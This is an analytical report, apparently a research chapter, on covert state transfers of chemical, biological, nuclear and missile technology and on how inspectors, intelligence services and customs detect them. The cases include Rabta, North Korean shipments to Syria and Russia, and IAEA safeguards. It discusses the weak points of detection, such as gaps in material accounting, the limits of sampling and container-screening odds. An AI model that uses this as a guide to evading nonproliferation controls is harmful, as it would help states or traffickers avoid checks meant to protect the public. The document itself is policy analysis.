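*Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (Helms, 1989) contains a chronology of the warnings. Jesse Helms was an American senator who was attacking the West German government, but the chronology condenses that government's own report to its parliament. By his count, the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, sent 24 reports of Libyan chemical weapons activity between April 1980 and the end of 1988.

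The early reports were vague and sometimes wrong. They placed Libyan production at two sites other than Rabta, and several left unclear whether a nerve gas plant was finished or still under construction. The 1980 report did not mention Rabta, so the title of JTA's *W. Germany Confesses, Now Says It Knew of Gas Plant in 1980* is slightly misleading. Finance minister Gerhard Stoltenberg had a point when he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Confirms Libya Poison Gas Plant*, that early intelligence was too vague to justify legal action.

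A much more specific early warning came from the West German embassy in Moscow. It reported that Imhausen had a contract, arranged in Hong Kong, to supply a "pharmaceutical project" that might really be for Libya. The design called for glass pipes instead of steel ones, which suggested poison gas. The embassy added that a state-owned West German firm was involved. The chronology dates this report to July 1984 but lists it after one from December 1984, so the true year may be 1985.

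By mid-1987 the evidence was hard to dismiss. In June an allied intelligence service reported that a factory near Rabta was almost complete and could make one to three tons of the nerve gas sarin a day. In August the BND concluded from commercial satellite images that the building was most likely a chemical weapons plant. No one briefed Chancellor Helmut Kohl until 20 October 1988, 14 months later. An American note of May 1988 that named Imhausen reportedly took nearly eight months to reach the foreign minister.

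Publicity at first helped the suspects. The BND later reported that Imhausen had responded to a New York Times article about Libyan chemical weapons production in December 1987 by moving documents to a neighbouring country. The government in Bonn came under heavy pressure only after the newspaper put the German connection on its front page on 1 January 1989. In March 1990 prosecutors charged Imhausen's former head with violating export laws and evading taxes, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. A court later sent him to prison for five years. By then Libya had the plant, and in 2004 it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas that it had made there.

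Rabta falls between diversion and a covert transfer. Salzgitter, the state-owned firm, assigned 45 engineers to design the plant, but the chronology contains no sign that a minister ordered the work. By 1987 the government knew enough to ask questions, but it let deliveries continue. No treaty yet banned the possession of chemical weapons. According to *Proliferation Imhausen Rabta affair* (2018), the governments that met in Paris in January 1989 reaffirmed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical weapons, and committed to a future global ban.

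In the earlier model's terms, P was high by 1987 but r was close to zero. The exporters were based in the country best placed to stop the exports, and its officials had little to gain from embarrassing their own industry.

### North Korean shipments to Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2018) contains evidence that Syria kept buying equipment from North Korea after that. The panel monitored sanctions on North Korea until a Russian veto ended its work in 2024.

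The panel counted more than 40 previously unreported shipments from North Korea to Syria between 2012 and 2017, and linked 39 to named companies. Several of those companies were fronts for Syria's Scientific Studies Research Centre, which Western governments hold responsible for chemical weapons and missiles. The total includes missile-related goods and conventional arms as well as dual-use items, so it gives little indication of how many shipments were for chemical weapons.

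The chemical evidence is narrower. One government told the panel that a North Korean delegation had brought Syria special valves and thermometers in August 2016, of types known to be used in chemical weapons programmes. It also reported that North Korean technicians were working at chemical weapons and missile sites in three places. Syria replied that the only North Koreans in the country were sports coaches training athletes and gymnasts under private contracts. The panel asked for supporting documents but had not received any.

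Two governments also stopped cargoes that a Chinese trading company had sent to Damascus in January 2017. The panel inspected the 13 containers and found enough acid-resistant tiles to cover 5,000 square metres. The tiles were not on any control list. One government concluded from a technical analysis that they were for work at high temperatures, and another said such materials could line the inside walls of a chemical factory. Three earlier shipments of pipes, valves and cables from the same company had got through.

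The evidence linking the tiles to North Korea is weak. A government told the panel that it believed the tiles were part of a contract with KOMID, North Korea's main arms exporter, but the panel never obtained the contract. China said it had no evidence that the trading company did business with KOMID.

Any chemical plant could have used the tiles, so investigators had to rely on the buyer's identity. The watch lists of key goods that Albright and colleagues recommend for nuclear trade would have missed the tiles. Elsewhere in the investigation, a Damascus telephone number on the papers for a July 2017 shipment matched a known front company's. The same number had appeared on a missile-related cargo that South Korea seized in 2012. Checking buyers' contact details works only if front companies are slow to change them, and in this case it took years to produce a match.

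### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

Historians know of very few cases in which one state secretly gave another biological weapons or the means to make them. The 1981 American accusation about fungal toxins in Southeast Asia was never proved, and no other case has better public evidence.

There are good reasons to think such transfers really are rare. A state can collect many dangerous microbes from nature, sick animals or legitimate laboratories, so it may not need a foreign government's help. In the 1980s Iraq bought anthrax cultures from an American collection that had US export licences. Tacit knowledge is scarcer than the microbes, and people take it with them when they move.

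But observers would probably know of few transfers even if there had been many. A culture is tiny and the recipient can grow more of it, so one delivery is enough. No inspectors look for it, and a strain found later may have several possible origins. If outsiders had a 5% chance of proving any one transfer, the chance that ten transfers would all stay unproven would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they had a 20% chance, it would be about 11%. The absence of proven cases is therefore informative only if observers are fairly good at proving transfers, and nothing suggests that they are.

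The Soviet biological weapons programme gives some idea of how long a state can conceal an activity much larger than a transfer. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons work, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

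Western intelligence services suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. Satellites photographed unusual buildings, and in 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The doubt lasted until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, reached the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that year that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

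The Soviet programme took seventeen years to come to light, about as long as the slowest nuclear case, even though it had far more staff and a fatal accident. A secret gift of cultures could involve only a few couriers and scientists. But the comparison is limited because the Soviet state controlled who could leave the country and whom they met, whereas a transfer involves a second government, whose officials might be easier to recruit or more willing to talk.

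### North Korea's arms for Russia

North Korea has supplied Russia with ammunition and missiles for its war against Ukraine since the late summer of 2023. Russia voted for the Security Council resolutions that ban this trade. The case has left a fuller public record than any other recent secret supply between states. It isn't about dual-use technology, however, because artillery shells have no civilian use.

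On 16 October 2023, only about two months after the first voyages, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, published an analysis of dozens of satellite images showing two Russian ships carrying what it judged to be North Korean munitions. The Moscow Times' *Russian Ships Seen Unloading N. Korean Cargo Near Ukraine in 'Likely' Arms* (2023) reported the findings.

Analysts built the case by combining sources that were incomplete in different ways. Ships normally broadcast their positions, but these often stopped, sometimes for months. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington searched hundreds of commercial satellite images and found the ships at the North Korean port of Rajin and at ports in Russia's Far East. Governments supplied images showing the containers' route by rail to ammunition depots near Ukraine.

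Only evidence from the battlefield showed what was in the containers. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of a ballistic missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the researchers identified the missile as North Korean by its steering parts, the pattern of bolts around its igniter and the Korean characters on some components. Another missile carried the number 113, which probably stands for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. If so, Russia fired it within months of its manufacture. Reuters and the Open Source Centre, a research group, also checked their shipping analysis against Russian artillery reports that Ukraine had intercepted.

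The monitoring team, a group of eleven countries, took over from the UN panel. Its figures come from individual governments that oppose Russia, so estimates by independent researchers are a useful check on them.

| Who made the estimate | Period | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| White House | September 2023 to February 2024 | More than 10,000 containers |
| Open Source Centre and Reuters | August 2023 to March 2025 | At least 15,800 containers, 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds |
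| A government in the monitoring team | September 2023 to early 2025 | More than 20,000 containers |
| South Korean defence intelligence | To July 2025 | About 28,000 containers |
| IStories and Open Source Centre | Two and a half years, published March 2026 | 8 to 11 million rounds in at least 112 voyages |
| South Korean defence intelligence | To March 2026 | About 33,000 containers, equal to more than 15 million 152 mm shells |

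The researchers' estimates are consistently lower. IStories' *Inside the Pipeline* (2026), an investigation by a Russian news outlet that obtained the ships' movement logs, implies 70,000 to 100,000 rounds per voyage. According to the monitoring team's report, 49 shipments in 2024 carried as many as 9 million rounds, or about 184,000 each. The South Korean figure, from The Korea Herald's *N. Korea ships 33,000 containers of weapons to Russia*, treats every container as if it held one type of shell, although some held other things. Observers know fairly well how many voyages took place, but they can only estimate what the ships carried.

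Exposure did not stop the shipments, though they did slow down. The South Korean totals imply about 1,300 containers a month until July 2025 and about 600 a month after that. The Maritime Executive's *North Korean Missile Shipments to Russia Continue, but May Have Peaked* (2025) suggests that an earlier dip had a more ordinary cause than exposure, since North Korea had probably used up its old stocks and was sending newly made shells. The Straits Times' *North Korea preparing further Russia troop deployments, no sign move imminent* reports that South Korea's defence ministry said in August 2026 that supplies were continuing, including ballistic missiles.

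Ukraine's military intelligence has since claimed that North Korea temporarily halted some deliveries because of a quarrel with Russia that began in October (Bremer 2026, *Kyiv claims North Korea temporarily halted arms shipments to Russia over dispute*). If the claim is true, the quarrel interrupted deliveries, which three years of publicity had not done. Ukraine also attacked the Angara, one of the four ships that the monitoring team had named, with drones in November 2026 (Sokolin 2026, *Ukraine attacks Russian freighter accused of smuggling North Korean arms in past*).

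Russia had little to fear from being caught. It can veto any new UN penalty, and Western governments had already sanctioned it heavily over the war. It also had much to gain. RUSI's *Brothers in Arms* estimates that North Korean rounds may have made up 40% of Russia's ammunition. With r so low and G so high, even certain detection would not deter Russia. The monitoring team still recommends publicising violations to deter others, which might work better on the shippers, banks and smaller states whose help Russia and North Korea need.

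Outsiders know much less about what Russia sends back, which includes the technology that arms control most needs to track. The monitoring team's report mentions at least one mobile air defence vehicle, jamming equipment, and battlefield data that has made North Korean missiles more accurate. South Korean intelligence sees signs that Russian help with advanced technology has fallen short of North Korea's hopes. Each of these claims is a single sentence from unnamed officials, without the images and serial numbers that document the shells.

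### Size, people and signals

| Case | Size of what moved | Distinguishability | People involved | What revealed it | Time until outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-3 missiles | Very large | High once the base took shape | Few planners, then crews and builders | Photograph of the base, possibly a tip | About 2 years from the deal |
| Rabta | A whole plant | Low, apart from design details | Dozens of engineers, many firms | Intelligence reports, intercepts, satellite images | About 2 to 3 years from the first warning about Imhausen |
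| North Korea to Syria | Crates and containers | Low | Small teams, front companies | Shipping papers, government tips | Up to 5 years |
| Soviet biological programme (not a transfer) | Dozens of sites | Low | Tens of thousands | Defectors | 17 years |
| North Korea to Russia | Thousands of containers | Low in transit, high after use | Ship crews, port and rail workers, soldiers | Satellite images, ship tracking, debris | About 2 months |

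The two transfers discovered fastest involved large cargoes, which fits the simple prediction that larger cargoes are found sooner. But size helped only when an observer was already looking in the right place. Dozens of analysts were watching Russia's ports in 2023, but hardly anyone was studying the Saudi desert in 1987.

The number of people involved is a poor guide to how long a secret lasts. The largest group in the table kept its secret longest, because its members could rarely meet a foreigner alone. Imhausen's partners could travel and talk freely, and word of their project reached a West German embassy within a few years at most.

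The nuclear histories suggested that outsiders usually need an insider to explain what they have seen. That was also true of the Soviet programme, but outsiders could identify the missile base and the shells without an insider's help. A DF-3 needs a launch site with a recognisable layout, and a missile fired at a city leaves debris there. Most dual-use technology provides neither kind of evidence, since a centrifuge or a fermenter can run for years inside an ordinary building. Even the debris that identified North Korea's missiles was available only because Russia had used them.

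Earlier discovery also did not ensure that governments took the goods away. Saudi Arabia kept its missiles, Libya finished its plant and Russia fired most of its shells. The clearest interdiction in these cases was of the 13 containers of tiles, which were part of five shipments that had cost the Syrian buyers about $320,000 in total.

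## Records of inspection and interdiction

Inspectors, customs services and UN investigators handle many more cases than historians can reconstruct, and some of them publish what they find. Their records give some idea of what they tend to catch.

### Who found the secret sites

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, checked the fuel of its research reactors and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing several ways to enrich uranium, partly in undeclared buildings on the same site. The programme came to light only after the Gulf War, when an Iraqi defector described large magnetic machines for separating uranium. In June 1991, inspectors photographed some of these machines on trucks leaving a military base while soldiers fired warning shots. The inspectors were effective once they knew what to look for, but by then Iraq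 had been defeated and was under orders to let them in almost anywhere.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and requires states to declare more of their activities, including uranium mining. More than 135 states had signed one by the time the National Academies reviewed the system. A state with a protocol also reports its exports of equipment made specifically for nuclear use, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm them. Safeguards now cover some of the trade in equipment as well as nuclear material, though a secret supplier would leave its shipment out of the report.

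Iran had no such protocol in force when it started building at Natanz, and exiles publicly exposed that site in 2002. Intelligence services found the next site, a tunnel complex at Fordow, near the city of Qom. American, British and French agencies had been watching it for some time before Iran reported it to the IAEA in September 2009, apparently because Iran had realised that they knew. The three governments publicly disclosed the site four days later. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges and none was running yet, so in principle there was still time to stop it. Iran finished the plant anyway and later enriched uranium there.

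In North Korea, inspectors found the discrepancy themselves. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. IAEA laboratories measured how far the plutonium and the waste had decayed, and the results pointed to several rounds of separation over about three years. The main difference from Iraq and Iran is that North Korea had invited the inspectors to the site.

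### Counting material and wiping surfaces

Material accounting works like a bank audit. For each site, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers and analyse small samples, then compare the results with the state's declaration. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Measurements always have some error, so the results rarely match the declaration exactly at a plant that handles powders or liquids. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, an annual balance has an uncertainty of 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. If inspectors draw up the balance every month instead, about 670 kg passes through between counts and the uncertainty falls to about 7 kg.

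This method can detect material that leaves a declared stock but not a secret gift that arrives, because the recipient never records the gift and its books still balance. The National Academies add that safeguards traditionally begin only partway through the conversion of uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, so the accounts of a state without an Additional Protocol don't cover its uranium ore either.

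Environmental sampling, which the IAEA adopted in the 1990s, lets inspectors gather evidence without relying on the state's records. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, as they did in Iran, to pick up particles of uranium or plutonium, which can be as small as about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Laboratories then measure the particles' isotopes (variants of an element with different masses). A uranium particle enriched to 60% shows that somebody enriched uranium to that level, whatever the state has declared.

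Uranium particles are hard to get rid of. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors out of a workshop in Tehran for months and renovated it before they could take samples, but laboratories still found enriched uranium in the samples. In 2008 laboratories found particles of processed uranium in samples from Al Kibar, where Syria had removed the whole building. Syria said the particles came from the bombs Israel had dropped on the site.

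Sampling is much less useful for detecting a transfer in progress. A plant sheds particles in one place for years, and inspectors can return to it, whereas a shipment is in transit for a few days, usually in sealed packaging. The IAEA also has no right to swab a foreign lorry or aircraft, even if it knows which one is carrying the goods. New centrifuge parts and drawings carry no uranium. Tracing a particle to a supplier also requires a sample from that supplier for comparison. The IAEA could match the particles in Iran to Pakistani equipment because Pakistan agreed to send it some old centrifuge parts. A government that had ordered the transfer might have refused. According to the National Academies, the agency has asked for better ways to determine the age and origin of particles.

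### Lost access in Iran

All of these methods require inspectors to be in the country, and in Iran they have mostly been absent since June 2025. The IAEA stopped its checks on 13 June, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides signed a new arrangement in Cairo that September, and in November IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. Iran cancelled the arrangement the next day. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the agency's latest report, gives this chronology.

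Since a second war began on 28 February 2026, IAEA inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out, this gap in verification is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

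The IAEA's last estimate was that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in a bomb, which is more than ten times the 25 kg the agency uses as its benchmark for one weapon. The agency doesn't know exactly where at Isfahan Iran's newest enrichment plant is. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels where Iran keeps 60% enriched uranium, but outsiders can't tell from the images what the vehicles carried.

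If Iran secretly gave some of its uranium to another state, or received more, inspectors could not detect the transfer from the uranium accounts, because they have no recent figure to compare with. Even after they return, they may struggle to distinguish uranium that Iran moved from uranium that the bombing buried.

### How states stop a cargo

When inspectors can't watch a site or don't know about it, governments can still try to seize the goods in transit. The actions they may take depend on where the goods are. The table follows *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Dunne 2013), a study by a former British customs official.

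| Where the cargo is | Who can act | Legal grounds |
|---|---|---|
| International waters | A navy | Permission from the flag state (the country where the ship is registered), or a ship without a nationality |
| A port, including goods that are only changing ships | Local customs officers | A national law that covers the goods |
| National airspace | The country below | Its right to refuse passage or intercept the aircraft |

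Most interdictions happen in port, where customs officers don't need a foreign government's consent. However, they can't enforce a Security Council ban until it is part of their national law. Dunne calls boarding at sea one of the least likely operations, though it gets the most attention.

Officers also need to know where to look. If a large port can open only a random 1% of its containers, someone who sends 20 illicit containers separately has an 82% chance of getting all of them through. If a tip narrows the search to 200 containers on one ship, officers can open every one, much as the Italians did with the BBC China. Manufacturers can also provide tips. Albright and colleagues want governments to warn companies about suspicious buyers and companies to report odd requests, which could stop a sale before anything is shipped. A government that supplies goods from its own factories would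 avoid this check.

### The So San

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped a North Korean freighter, the So San, in the Arabian Sea at the request of the United States. According to Ahlström's 2005 chapter *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, the boarding party found 15 short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid, an ingredient of rocket fuel, under sacks of cement.

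The Spanish boarded the ship on the grounds that it had no nationality. Kerr reports in *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* that, according to a State Department spokesman, the ship flew no flag and its name was obscured. But the ship was registered in Cambodia, and Ahlström notes that sources disagree about whether it was flying a Cambodian flag. Dunne doubts that the search was legal in any case, because searching the hold is an unusual way to find out where a ship is registered.

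The missiles turned out to be a lawful purchase by Yemen. Neither Yemen nor North Korea had signed an agreement that forbade the sale (Carnegie Endowment, 2002). The White House said there was "no provision under international law prohibiting Yemen from accepting delivery". The United States released the ship two days after the boarding. *U.S. Releases Ship With Scuds* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) reports that Washington first obtained a new promise from Yemen to stop buying such weapons from North Korea.

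Better intelligence would not have kept the missiles from Yemen. UN resolutions of 2006 and 2009 have since banned North Korean missile exports. But Dunne argues that a navy in the same situation would still have to ask Cambodia's permission, and could seize the missiles only if Cambodia had written the ban into its own law.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

The So San's release embarrassed Spain and the United States, and in May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative. Its members promise to help one another stop shipments connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. The initiative started with 11 states and had 102 by 2013. It has no treaty and creates no new legal powers, so it would not have changed the outcome for the So San. Members gain practice, contacts and a reason to fix gaps in their own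 laws.

It is hard to say how much the initiative has stopped. In May 2005 the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in the previous nine months. Another American official later spoke of roughly two dozen in the year to April 2006. Neither gave a list that outsiders could check. Governments have reasons to withhold one, since naming a ship can expose the source of the tip and embarrass a partner that would rather help quietly. But without a list, outsiders cannot tell how many of the cargoes mattered, or how many the same states would have stopped anyway. Dunne would judge the initiative by how much its members improve at carrying out interdictions when asked, which is easier to observe than the number of cargoes stopped.

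Secrecy about interdictions also weakens deterrence somewhat, because a supplier that loses a cargo learns something about the risk, but other governments considering a similar deal may never hear of the loss.

### The UN panel on North Korea

The UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea published its cases. The Security Council created the panel in 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, and it issued 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. It collected information from governments, companies and shipping records, and inspected seized goods when the state holding them agreed. It could not search ships or make anyone answer its questions. NK News' *UN PoE finds N. Korea continues to sell military, sanctioned items* lists seven countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and China, where the panel had looked into possible violations and interdictions for a single report.

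In 2016 Egyptian customs officers seized about 30,000 North Korean rocket-propelled grenades from a freighter after an American tip. American officials later told reporters that the Egyptian military was the buyer. Without outside pressure, the customs officers would probably not have seized a cargo that their own armed forces had ordered.

The panel could recommend penalties, but the Security Council's sanctions committee had to approve them by consensus. In 2023 the panel recommended listing 20 ships that had received banned goods at sea. The UN has listed no new ships since 2018, largely because China and Russia object, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet*. North Korea has since replaced many of its listed ships, and fewer than ten of the 160 ships that observers recorded in 2024 were on the list.

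The panel's last report, released on 7 March 2024, described hundreds of containers travelling from North Korea to Russia on ships that included the Angara. Three weeks later Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and its mandate ran out on 30 April. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) considers the shipping evidence reason enough for the veto. Arms Control Today's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reports that five governments called the veto an attempt to silence investigations. Russia had another possible motive, because it had wanted an expiry date for the sanctions themselves. If its critics are right, Russia disliked official exposure enough to veto the panel's renewal, even while the arms shipments continued.

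The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team replaced the panel that October. After its report on the arms shipments, it published one on cybercrime and, in September 2026, one on North Koreans working abroad. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries, although UN members had to send them home by 2019. The top of that range is nearly three times the bottom, which shows how poorly outsiders can count even people who live and work abroad for years.

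The team treats the North Korean workers mainly as a source of money for weapons, but some of them build military drones in Russian factories. If they take those skills home, North Korea will gain tacit knowledge without importing any machines. Russia admits some of the workers on student visas, so travel records alone would not show what they do.

The successor has less standing than the panel had. Its members all oppose North Korea, and Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members don't think the team has the same authority as a body with a UN mandate. The team tries to make up for this by letting the countries it names respond before it publishes, and it contacted 35 of them before the September report. It can also get results without the Council. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as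 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the team's members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activities and overseas workers. North Korea replied that sanctions would not work.

### What the trafficking database counts

Most incidents in the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database probably did not involve trafficking or malicious use, so its total is not a count of how often nuclear material crosses borders illegally. States reported 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359, or about 11 a year, probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably did not, and the motive in the remaining 24% is unclear.

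Most cases involve lost, stolen or discarded radioactive material. Thieves often want the scrap metal. The database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, almost 55% of them during authorised transport (Nuclear Engineering International). States reported 147 incidents in 2024, and IAEA (2025) classed three of them as likely trafficking or malicious use. The number rose to 236 in 2025, but the increase came from late reports of older incidents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025.

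The IAEA's trafficking database reveals little about transfers between states, so a year with few incidents is not evidence that states made no secret transfers. Participating governments supply the reports, and the IAEA classifies each incident using what the reporting state tells it. A government that had secretly sold uranium would be unlikely to report itself. The database also covers material outside regulatory control, whereas material in a covert transfer may never leave government hands. The uranium that Khan says was flown from Urumqi in 1982 would not have met this definition even if the database had existed then. The database does not cover centrifuges, drawings or visiting engineers.

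### Tests with a known answer

Records of seizures don't include the number of shipments that got past. Undercover tests avoid this problem, because the testers know what they sent.

In December 2005, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, drove small radioactive sources into the United States through one northern and one southern border crossing. Radiation monitors sounded the alarm at both, but officers let the investigators in after questioning them. Two attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that a working detector does not guarantee an interdiction. The sources also gave off more radiation than the same amount of highly enriched uranium would, so the monitors might detect bomb material less reliably.

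The US border agency ran a much larger series of its own, with 144 covert operations at 86 places between 2006 and 2013. The Accountability Office reviewed them in 2014 and found that success in stopping the material varied between airports, seaports, land crossings and inland checkpoints. The public version of the review leaves out the success rates, which protects the weakest sites but prevents outsiders from estimating q for nuclear material at a border.

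Radiation detectors also give false alarms, because ordinary goods such as ceramics, bananas and cat litter are slightly radioactive. Officers at a big port may have to clear hundreds of these alarms a day, and an officer who has seen thousands without a real case has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year trial with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a Washington research group. The researchers used machine learning to look for companies that might be trading in goods for nuclear weapons programmes. They applied it to more than four million records, which produced 50 new leads for analysts to examine. Automated preparation of the data helped them identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies as earlier manual work had. The US government later added at least ten of the entities found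 by the project to an export control list.

Those ten are encouraging, but they do not establish a success rate, because the summary omits how many of them were among the 50 leads, how many leads turned out to be innocent, and how many guilty companies the software missed. A government listing is also weaker confirmation than a seizure or a conviction.

The missing error rate matters because guilty companies are rare. A database of 100,000 companies might include 20 that supply secret weapons programmes. If software catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent companies, it produces 116 names, and only 14% of them are guilty. A team of analysts could check 116 companies, so the software would still be useful, but no government could punish a company on that evidence alone. At an error rate of one in 100, the list would grow to more than 1,000 names.

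The trial searched only commercial records, and a government can move goods without using commercial freight. The trial therefore doesn't support the Nuclear Threat Initiative's suggestion that it may one day be impossible for a proliferator to evade detection.

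## Statistical studies of missed transfers and of responses

Nobody knows how many secret transfers governments have made, unlike in an undercover border test, where the tester knows how many radioactive sources got through. Political scientists have collected the known cases of nuclear help and compared the states involved with those that gave or received none. This lets them look for patterns that a single case can't reveal, such as whether suppliers hold back when exposure would harm them.

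### Three collections of nuclear data

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) collected cases of "sensitive nuclear assistance" between 1945 and 2000. A state counts as a recipient if a capable supplier state helped it to design or build nuclear weapons, gave it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it to build a plant for enriching uranium or for reprocessing used fuel to separate plutonium. Help with reactors, uranium mining or missiles doesn't count. Kroenig required at least two sources for each case and found 12 recipients.

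| Supplier | Recipients, with the year each first received sensitive help from any state |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China (1958) |
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) |
| China | Pakistan (1974), Iran (1984), Algeria (1986) |
| Pakistan | Iran (1984), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) |

Some of this help was public: France's work for Japan and West Germany's for Brazil were open commercial contracts. The list gives the year help began but not the year outsiders learned of it, so it can't show how long the secret transfers stayed secret. It also leaves out North Korea's help to Syria, because it doesn't count reactors.

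Three of the 12 recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan), or 25%, had nuclear weapons by 2000, compared with six of the roughly 140 other states in the data, or about 4%. The recipients may have differed from the others in many ways, so Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance that a state without the bomb will get one in a given year. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, sensitive help multiplied that chance by about eight, or by about four among the 18 states that had weapons programmes.

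These multipliers are very uncertain, with standard errors that imply a 95% range of about 2 to 28 for the first and 1.1 to 17 for the second. Kroenig could drop any one of the three successful recipients and still find an effect, but not any two. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, added a broader index of national power to the analysis and report that this overturns Kroenig's result. If they are right, strong states were more likely to build the bomb whether or not anybody helped them.

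The yes-or-no measure also hides large differences in how much help countries received. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let its scientists watch French nuclear tests. Egypt is on the same list, although in his text Kroenig treats it as a country that failed to get the bomb because nobody gave it substantial help.

Fuhrmann studied open trade instead, looking at more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers mainly wanted to strengthen allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that recipients of civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons. Kroenig looked only at foreign help with building reactors and found that recipients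 were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. Cooperation agreements can also cover training and research, which may explain some of the difference.

Civilian agreements are poor warning signs because there are so many of them. Kroenig's list contains 14 pairs of supplier and recipient known to have traded sensitive help, and civilian agreements outnumbered these pairs by more than 140 to 1.

The third collection covers nuclear latency, the technical ability to build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants that states built between 1939 and 2012. Another version lists 241 plants in 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons. It records foreign help at 70 plants, counting only help that a government approved.

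This is the only one of the three collections that records secrecy directly. The coders marked a plant as covert if open sources suggested that the outside world did not know about it when construction began. By this measure, 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret. Secrecy is therefore common for such plants, but the figure doesn't show how often it works, because every covert plant in the data was later discovered. The coding also applies to the plant rather than to any foreign help, so a plant marked as covert may have been built with parts that another government supplied openly.

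### How many transfers are missing

Suppose that outsiders know of 10 secret transfers. If half of all transfers are eventually discovered, there were about 20 in total, but if only one in five is, there were about 50. The 10 known cases would look the same either way, so studying them more closely can't show which total is right. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because researchers can study only the cases that were discovered.

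Kroenig argues in a footnote that secret transfers "generally become known within a few years", and that missing cases are therefore not a serious concern in data that end in 2000. Khan's sales give reason to doubt this. His sales to Iran stayed hidden for about 16 years, and somebody compiling the same list from public sources in 2000 would have missed two of the 12 recipients, Libya and North Korea.

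Kroenig published nine years after his data end, which left time for hidden transfers to come to light. How many did depends on the rate of discovery. If a hidden transfer has a 20% chance of being discovered each year, 13% are still hidden after nine years. If the chance is 10%, 39% are. The chance also differs between transfers. Conspicuous ones are discovered first, so those still hidden are increasingly the ones that left few traces, such as gifts of drawings.

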